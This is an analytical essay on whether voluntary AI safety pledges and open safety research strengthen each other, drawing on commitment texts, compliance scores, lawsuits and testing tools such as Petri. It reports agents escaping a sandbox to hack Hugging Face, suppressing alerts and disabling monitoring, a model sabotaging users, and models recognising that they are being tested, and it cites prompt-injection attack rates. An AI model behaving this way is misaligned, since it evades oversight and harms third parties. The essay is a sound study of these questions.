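# Voluntary AI safety commitments and open safety research: whether they strengthen or weaken each other

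## The two instruments and what it means for them to work together

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made voluntary public promises about safety. Over the same period, these companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes have published research on how to test AI systems and make them less dangerous. The Biden administration called the promises "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

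How pledges and research affect each other matters for deciding where to direct money and effort. If a pledge does most of its good when outsiders have published tests that can check whether companies are keeping it, a government that obtains a pledge also has a reason to fund those tests. If good published tests would lead companies to behave in much the same way without a pledge, the effort of negotiating one might do more good elsewhere.

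### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its safety conduct without being legally required to. Sixteen organisations made one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. The company sets thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot do so.

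One such threshold is the level that OpenAI's framework labels "High" for biology and chemistry. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes it in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). A model reaches this level when it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk.

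The main commitments to date are these:

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accept eight White House commitments, the text of which is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join, as the White House announced.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first company safety framework; METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025.
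- 21 May 2024: sixteen organisations agree to the Seoul commitments.
- 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI add their names to the Seoul list, according to MLex (2025).
- 4 August 2026: leading developers agree to a government review of frontier models before release, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House Accord on safety controls and audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
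- 3 December 2026: the Accord's signatories accept dates for carrying it out, the earliest of them 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

One item on the list, the August 2026 arrangement, does not neatly fit the definition of a public promise. The administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what its thresholds are. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quoted, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

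Safety frameworks have become less voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law leaves much of the content to the company, and the company can revise it later. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

### Open safety research

Open safety research consists of methods, measurements and findings about the safety of AI systems that anyone may read, use and check. LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark of tasks from biological research, is a small and typical example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different people can give the same test to different models.

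Anthropic used LAB-Bench when it examined whether its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make a biological weapon. According to METR, the company also ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen. Anyone with access to the model can run LAB-Bench on it and compare the score with Anthropic's. However, the benchmark doesn't oblige developers to run it or to withhold a model if they dislike the score.

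### Three kinds of sharing

People who ask AI companies to be more open may be asking for different things. A company that publishes safety findings explains how to detect or reduce a danger, for example by releasing a test or a method for blocking harmful requests. A company that publishes capability findings reports what a model can do, or how to make it do more. A company that discloses its conduct reports whether it ran the tests it promised, what it learned, and what it then decided.

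In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluation, the LAB-Bench tasks are open safety research, and the model's score on them is a capability finding. Whether Anthropic ran the test when its own framework required it, and whether the score changed any decision about release, are facts about the company's conduct.

The Seoul text in AGORA has separate clauses on research, public reporting and openness about conduct. Signatories commit to contribute to the science of identifying and reducing AI risks, and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do. They also commit to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This exception applies to information about a company's conduct, and the company decides when to use it. A developer can therefore publish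 a lot of excellent safety research while outsiders remain unable to tell whether it followed its own framework.

Safety findings and capability findings are hard to separate in practice. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: work on a safety measure may also advance what models can do, and some safety measures need advanced models to work at all. A related problem is that a safety warning can help both regulators and people looking for a tool to misuse. For example, METR notes that before adding safeguards, OpenAI judged versions of deep research, its tool for long investigations on the web, to be close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

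Who receives safety information matters too. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, read the July 2023 commitments as promising that companies would tell each other about best practices and how malicious users get around safeguards, while the public would get more detail on what models can and cannot do. The fact sheet in AGORA also names governments, civil society and academia as recipients of safety information. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing best practices. Information shared only among members of such a body may well prevent harm, but outsiders cannot check it, and it is not open safety research in the sense used here.

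### Public goods and collective action

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. Blomquist and colleagues give international examples. Anyone can fish in the ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. A satellite network can serve one more user without leaving less for the rest, but its operator can refuse access, which makes it a club good. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can use it up or shut others out.

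A published safety method is a public good, like a stable climate. When a second developer adopts a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the test still works just as well for the first, and once it is on the open web, nobody can withhold it from a third. Only the second of these properties depends on the decision to publish. If developers shared the test only within an industry forum, it would be a club good.

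Public goods attract free riding, which means benefiting from others' research or good conduct without contributing. The company that pays for a safety finding bears the whole expense, while the benefit spreads to its rivals and to people who never buy its products. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may supply too little safety, though that need not mean none. They also describe "privileged groups", actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others contribute. They have states in mind, but a large developer that needs a safety method for its own products is in a similar position, and publishing the method once it exists may add little expense.

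A safety promise faces a different difficulty, which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark of OpenAI describe in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Every developer might prefer that all of them test thoroughly before release, but each may still cut its own testing short because a rival that tests less could reach the market first. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what seems sensible for itself and all of them end up with an outcome that none wanted. The three researchers write that developers "cooperate" here by taking proper precautions while still competing, and that they are more willing to do so if they expect their competitors to do the same.

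The OpenAI researchers name five conditions that make such cooperation easier:

- trust that rivals will reciprocate;
- large shared gains from safe development;
- little harm to a company if a rival breaks ranks;
- little advantage to be had from breaking ranks;
- heavy losses for everyone if something goes wrong.

They illustrate the fourth with USB connectors. A manufacturer has no reason to depart from the standard, since a different plug would fit almost no devices.

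Research could affect several of these conditions. The OpenAI researchers argue that companies would be less tempted to skip precautions if they were cheaper and easier to take. They also expect that companies will more readily agree to hold back a dangerous system if somebody has identified how it could fail, and that joint work on safety benchmarks can build trust. These arguments suggest that research makes promises easier to keep, but they are based on incentives, without data, and the researchers worked for a company with an interest in the answer.

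The same reasoning can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If research makes a precaution so cheap that every developer adopts it for ordinary commercial reasons, a promise to adopt it adds nothing. A smaller reduction in cost can make the promise more valuable, because the promise is then enough to get undecided companies to adopt the precaution.

### A test for complements and substitutes

Two measures are complements if each reduces harm more when the other is present, and substitutes if each reduces harm less when the other is present. To state this exactly, let *c* equal 1 if commitments are present and 0 if they are absent, and let *r* do the same for open research. Let *S*(*c*, *r*) be the harm prevented in each case. Commitments and research are complements if

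*S*(1,1) − *S*(0,1) > *S*(1,0) − *S*(0,0).

The left side is what commitments add where open research exists, and the right side is what they add where it does not. If the right side is larger, commitments and open research are substitutes. If the sides are equal, neither instrument changes the value of the other.

Rearranging the inequality gives *S*(1,1) − *S*(1,0) > *S*(0,1) − *S*(0,0), which is the same condition with research and commitments swapped. So if open research raises the value of commitments, commitments raise the value of open research by the same amount. The causal effect may still run in only one direction, as when a published test exposes a broken promise.

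In an invented example with made-up numbers, a country with neither instrument suffers 100 serious AI incidents a year. With commitments alone, companies promise to test their models, but each devises its own weak test, and the country avoids 10 incidents. With open research alone, good tests exist, but only some companies run them, and the country avoids 20. With both, companies have promised to test and have good tests to use, and the country avoids 45.

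| Incidents avoided per year (invented) | No open research | Open research |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 0 | 20 |
| Commitments | 10 | 45 |

Commitments add 25 where research exists (45 − 20) and 10 where it does not (10 − 0), so the two are complements.

If the two together prevent 28 incidents instead of 45, commitments add only 8 to the 20 that research prevents. That is fewer than the 10 they prevent alone, so the two count as substitutes, although the country is still better off with both than with either alone. Neither instrument has interfered with the other. Commitments prevent a tenth of the incidents in both cases, but they add less after research because only 80 of the original 100 incidents remain.

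If the last figure is 15, adding commitments to research reduces the number of incidents avoided from 20 to 15. This might happen if companies used their pledges as a reason to keep outside researchers away. The formula gives "substitutes" for both 28 and 15, even though the country should keep both instruments if the figure is 28 and would do better without the commitments if it is 15.

### Why evidence that meets the test is rare

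To apply the formula to real developers, a researcher would need comparable companies in all four situations: with both instruments, with commitments only, with open research only, and with neither. The researcher would have to measure harm the same way in each. Ideally, chance or something close to it would decide which companies made commitments. Otherwise a selection effect may distort the comparison, because companies that were already careful may be the ones that sign, and their good record would be mistaken for a result of signing.

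For AI, situations without open research are almost impossible to find because the research is a public good. A published test is available to signatories and non-signatories on the same day. One could look back to the years before a given body of research existed, but models were far weaker then, which might explain any difference in harm.

Companies without commitments are also scarce. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting in September 2026 without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. But Microsoft and Amazon still have commitments, since both accepted the 2023 and Seoul commitments and have published safety frameworks. Signing a commitment also doesn't mean that a company has fulfilled it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six Seoul signatories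 that had not yet published the framework they had promised.

Harm is hard to measure directly because prevented catastrophes go unrecorded and serious incidents are too rare to compare small groups of companies. Researchers therefore tend to use measures that should correlate with less harm, such as the number of frameworks published or tests completed, but a company can do well on these without becoming safer.

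Most of the available evidence about AI covers only part of the formula. Even a flawless comparison of today's signatories with non-signatories would estimate only *S*(1,1) − *S*(0,1), the value of commitments in a world that already has open research. It could show that commitments help, but not whether they would help less without the research. Answering that requires studying single mechanisms, such as whether a published test let an outsider catch a broken promise, or older industries in which data became public at a known date or only some firms signed a pledge.

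## What a voluntary commitment can enforce

No court or regulator enforces a company's voluntary commitment, but the commitment can still change what the company does if five things happen. The text has to state clearly what the company will do, staff have to do it, and the company has to disclose what they did. If they fell short, someone has to notice, and the company has to lose something as a result. AI commitments have had problems with all five.

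### Wording and implementation

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one had to surpass. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that when more companies joined that September, the scope changed to models more powerful than the best one the signatory itself had produced. Under the July wording, the commitments did not apply to a company's strongest model yet if a rival already had a better one.

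Other clauses are so broad that it is hard to say what would break them. Signatories agreed "generally" to advance AI safety research and to protect children, with no indication of how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues observe that a company might protect children by stopping its model from producing abuse images, or by monitoring how young children use a chatbot. They recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it.

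Staff then have to put the text into practice by setting up routines, budgeting for the work and giving people the authority to delay a release. Companies sometimes announce this work before doing it. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta had followed through on its stated intention to detect insider threats (employees who might steal or leak a model), or Apple on its stated intention to label AI-generated images. Some promises also don't suit the companies that made them. All of the companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model, although a few of them mostly do not develop models.

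### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They studied all 16 signatories: 15 joined in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. One indicator is whether the company limits access to model weights to people whose jobs require it.

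A company earned the point if it had itself published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them each made all 480 judgements independently, one for each pairing of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the other 117 in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were ambiguous, which suggests that a company and its critics could also read the same promise differently in good faith.

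The average score was 52%, according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing the origin of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
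| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

For watermarking, at the top of the table, the researchers gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that had no flagship model generating images or audio. This added four points out of 30 to those companies' totals. For the security of model weights, at the bottom, 11 companies scored zero. One version of the paper also gives an average of 23% for security, because in that version the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default for not developing frontier models.

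Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research. Only five companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five were among those twelve. The other seven (Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and Scale AI) got credit for safety research without publishing the required test results for their own flagship models.

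Part of this gap comes from the scoring. To earn the point for evaluations, a company generally had to report tests for severe dangers such as biological or chemical weapons. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had all published safety results but got no credit because the results did not cover such weapons. The research point was easier to earn. Cohere earned it with a programme of research grants, and OpenAI earned it by writing its safety framework, which is closer to a commitment than to research.

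### What the scores cannot show

A score based on public evidence measures what companies disclose and is only an indirect guide to what they do. A developer that guards its model weights well but discloses nothing about it gets zero. Silence may be reasonable, since a detailed account of the defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each of the three security indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger.

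The scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied only on companies' published accounts, and they gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also acted against the promise. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

It is also unclear how much of the good conduct resulted from the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The study included only signatories,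 so it cannot separate this possible selection effect from any effect of signing.

The indicators also reflect the concerns of 2023, and none covers whether a developer can contain its own models during testing. In July 2026, models made by OpenAI, the company with the highest score, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

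### The White House Accord

The 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. The White House Accord of September 2026 goes further. It is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control that the six signatories agreed to adopt:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
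- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Trump administration and the companies set dates for these steps on 3 December 2026. Some of the promises in the White House statement, which Reuters quoted, are firmer than others.

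| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor | Companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | Companies "will aim" to do so |

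The Accord's dates make part of it easy to check, such as whether each company has hired an auditor by February 2027. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the signatories themselves are to "meet regularly to establish standards", and a company can pass a weak standard without being safe.

Internal teams and auditors could improve the detection of failures. Detection went badly wrong in the Hugging Face case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A team assigned to watch for such signs might have found them sooner.

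Under the Accord, however, the team and the auditor report to the company's board. None of the four layers includes publication, so whether outsiders hear of a failed audit may depend on the auditor's contract. The Accord also has no penalties for a signatory that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor.

Signatories would run a legal risk if they tried to discipline each other. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement among competitors to punish one of them could attract similar suits.

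### How Anthropic withdrew a promise

A company can also take back a clear promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

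Anthropic argued that a careful developer would not make the world safer by stopping alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the new version, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models. Chris Painter of METR told Time he worried that, with fixed thresholds gone, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

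Under the new condition, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is when a developer is most tempted to neglect safeguards. The old pledge might not have survived that pressure, and changing it openly was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But the change shows how little other companies can rely on such a promise when deciding how careful to be.

A pause that depends on competitors' progress is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to stop if it could not keep risks below its thresholds, but the Seoul text gives no outside body the power to decide whether a revised framework still satisfies it.

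### Reputation, staff and investors

A company that breaks or drops a promise may lose public trust, but this is not much of a penalty unless people can tell which companies kept their word. Companies tend to assess themselves generously. Meta claimed to have met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, although Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Few customers would discover such details unaided. Anthropic has made checking easier with a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

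Employees know much more than customers. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. A resignation like this alerts outsiders and deprives the company of a specialist who may be hard to replace. It also leaves the company without someone who would have pressed it to keep its promises. Governments can use employees' warnings later, and the California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff on the danger of irreversibly losing control of AI.

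Investors could make funding depend on a company's safety record, but the amounts they have invested suggest that other considerations matter more to them. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times put AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of this money probably arrived before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack, so the figure does not show how investors responded to it, but it does indicate the size of the rewards that any penalty for carelessness has to compete with.

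Investors also need better information to punish broken promises. As Crowell & Moring notes, an advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI.

### Consumer-protection law

A company can face legal consequences if it falsely tells the public that it is keeping a voluntary promise. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For a first offence the FTC usually obtains an order, and it can seek financial penalties if the company later violates the order. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

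An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Crowell & Moring, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. That second role may conflict with his role at the FTC.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing the company of concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence. This is a conventional consumer case because the people who heard the assurances also used the product.

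Consumer law is harder to apply to promises about how a developer tests unreleased models. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to write emails may never have read those promises, or may not have cared about them. If a test goes wrong, the victim may be a company that was never a customer, as in Hugging Face's case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The case relies in part on the company's own safety statements. The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring of its models, and sandboxes (test environments) strong enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. The key passage describes the assurances by subject and does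 not link them to a particular safety framework or to the White House commitments.

California makes two kinds of claim in its suit. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's unfair-competition law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI's statements matter most to this claim. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct endangered the community at large. California could in principle win on the nuisance claim even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

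According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is also seeking financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

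OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

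Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reported that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cited a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But publication also helps enforcement. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so without the company's publications, investigators would have had even less evidence.

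If California wins on the deception claim, promising safeguards that don't exist will become more expensive for companies, but they still won't have to promise anything. A lawyer might advise a client to replace "we test every model in an isolated environment", which a court could find false, with "we take containment seriously", which would be very hard to disprove. Deception law thus gives companies a reason to avoid the precise commitments that Wang and colleagues recommend.

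### How promises become law

Legislators can deal with this by requiring companies both to make a promise and to keep it. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does this for large frontier developers. It makes safety frameworks compulsory and forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small amount for companies that raise tens of billions, although an official finding that a company broke its own rules might hurt it in other ways.

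When a developer makes a material change to its framework, California's SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and explain its reasons. A developer could therefore remove a pledge to pause from its legally required framework, as long as it did so openly. Anthropic has written a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and it keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

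New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The authorities should then not have to wait for a victim or a journalist to reveal an incident, although they will still depend on the developer noticing it.

The European Union began with binding law. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework and report to the Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the Act by other means. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.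 For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Governments can also bind a single company by agreement. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report, describes an agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A state can obtain an enforceable promise without passing a new law if it has something to offer in return, as California did here with its approval.

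### Whether promises bring law closer or delay it

Voluntary commitments may prepare the way for law. Companies try out different procedures, and a legislature can then require the ones that seem workable. By the time California required safety frameworks, several developers had been writing them for two years. A company that already has a framework also has less reason to oppose a law that would make its competitors write one. In the 2023 White House text, the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

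The opposing argument is that promises relieve the pressure to legislate. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The Accord fits this concern. According to Crowell & Moring, the administration endorsed what President Trump called "self-policing" as calls for regulation mounted. The Accord's text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Three years after the first White House commitments, the federal government's main response to much more powerful models was another set of voluntary commitments.

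Neither argument is easy to prove from this record, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the promises, and it might have passed nothing. The promises did not deter state legislatures, and Crowell & Moring attributes the recent wave of state laws partly to alarm about cyber breaches by AI agents. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation. If it passes, the Accord will seem to have prepared for legislation more than delayed it.

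It is easier to see how promises affect what a law requires than when it passes. A legislature that starts from what companies have already promised may pass a law no stricter than those promises. SB 53 gives legal force to a kind of document that companies invented, and it does not require a developer to stop when its safeguards are inadequate. The European code, which rests on duties that legislators wrote, is stricter on this point because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. However, the signatories still make that judgement themselves, and two examples are not enough to establish a pattern.

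## What published safety research can do without any commitment

Nobody has to act on a published safety finding, but companies still use findings they never promised to use, usually because doing so is cheap or because ignoring them could become expensive.

### From publication to practice

Published research can make a safeguard cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives away Inspect, its software for building and running such tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". A developer might likewise adopt a published method instead of building its own. But it could still ignore a free method because engineers have to fit it to the company's systems, because running it takes computing power, or because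 a model that refuses more requests may annoy customers.

Research can also reveal a hazard that a company did not know its product had. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reports the model's scores on several public tests. On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, Grok 4.20 scored 54%, against a human baseline of 22%. xAI says it responded to its biology and chemistry results by adding filters that block requests for restricted knowledge. Because outsiders had written the tests, xAI could learn of the danger without first working out how to measure it.

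A company has less reason to act on a hazard if rival products are just as dangerous. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because its score on a public hacking test did not exceed that of the best existing models. A developer that applies this standard can make its models as dangerous as the leading ones, however dangerous those become.

Third, when outsiders can repeat an experiment, a company has to be more careful about what it claims, since a failed replication gives customers and journalists a reason to doubt what it says. But outsiders need the materials to do this. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, notes that developers release most models without the code used to train them. A company can prevent an unwelcome replication by withholding such materials.

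Finally, research can change what courts regard as reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, decided by a US appeals court in 1932, barges towed by two tugboats sank in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings. Tug owners had no general custom of supplying radios, but the court held the owner responsible because adequate sets were available at small cost. By the same logic, a developer that skips a cheap, well-known safety test may be negligent even if its rivals skip it too. However, somebody has to suffer harm, sue, and show that the test would have prevented the harm. A developer may reasonably expect this to take years or never happen.

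Customers can react sooner. A business buying an AI agent can ask how the agent did on AgentDojo, a public test of whether attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. xAI reported that such attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. Buyers care about this number because a successful attack could lose them money or data. They have less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

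### How a testing tool travelled from Anthropic to xAI

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, is an example of published safety research that a rival can use. One AI model, the auditor, puts the model under test into invented situations and talks to it over many turns. Another, the judge, then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery or helping with harmful requests.

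Anthropic first used automated auditors of this kind on its own models. It published Petri in October 2025, after the UK AI Security Institute had tried a pre-release version. On 22 January 2026 it released an improved version that adds 70 scenarios and makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested (Anthropic, *Petri 2.0*, 2026).

Eleven weeks later, on 7 April, xAI disclosed that it had audited Grok 4.20 with an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". xAI's staff wrote the starting scenarios, and the tool developed them into detailed situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. In the sabotage scenarios, Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14% of cases, down from 23% for Grok 4. But when its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged it to help with misuse, it did so in 32% of cases, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI had already made the model public when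 it reported these results.

The same document shows that xAI borrowed methods both for making models safer and for testing them. It trained Grok 4.20 to reason about xAI's refusal policy, an approach it calls "similar in spirit" to one that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. It also used a flattery test from Anthropic and a manipulation test from OpenAI.

This is fairly good evidence of adoption, because xAI had little reason to credit its competitors falsely. It is weaker evidence that the audit made Grok safer. xAI does not say what it changed as a result, and it used its own scenarios, so nobody can compare its rates directly with Anthropic's. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments and had its own safety framework, which may have influenced its decision to test for such risks at all. But no commitment required it to use Petri, and the simplest explanation is that it chose the tool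 because it was free and worked.

Evidence about the adoption of other tools is thinner. The UK AI Security Institute reports that companies use Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to it, but the number of contributors isn't evidence that any developer has changed a model because of a test. Anthropic presents Petri as a tool for the whole industry, but the outside user it named when announcing the third version is again the UK institute. With that version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral. This may help adoption, because a developer might not want to publish its scores on a test that a competitor controls.

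Publishing a test can also make it less informative. Models learn from internet text, which may include the test or discussions of it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a follow-up analysis of whether Meta's model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Meta found evidence of an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones with public materials. It said that the public availability of these materials may have contributed, and that none of the three evaluations concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. Open tests therefore need funding for regular renewal.

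### How much developers publish

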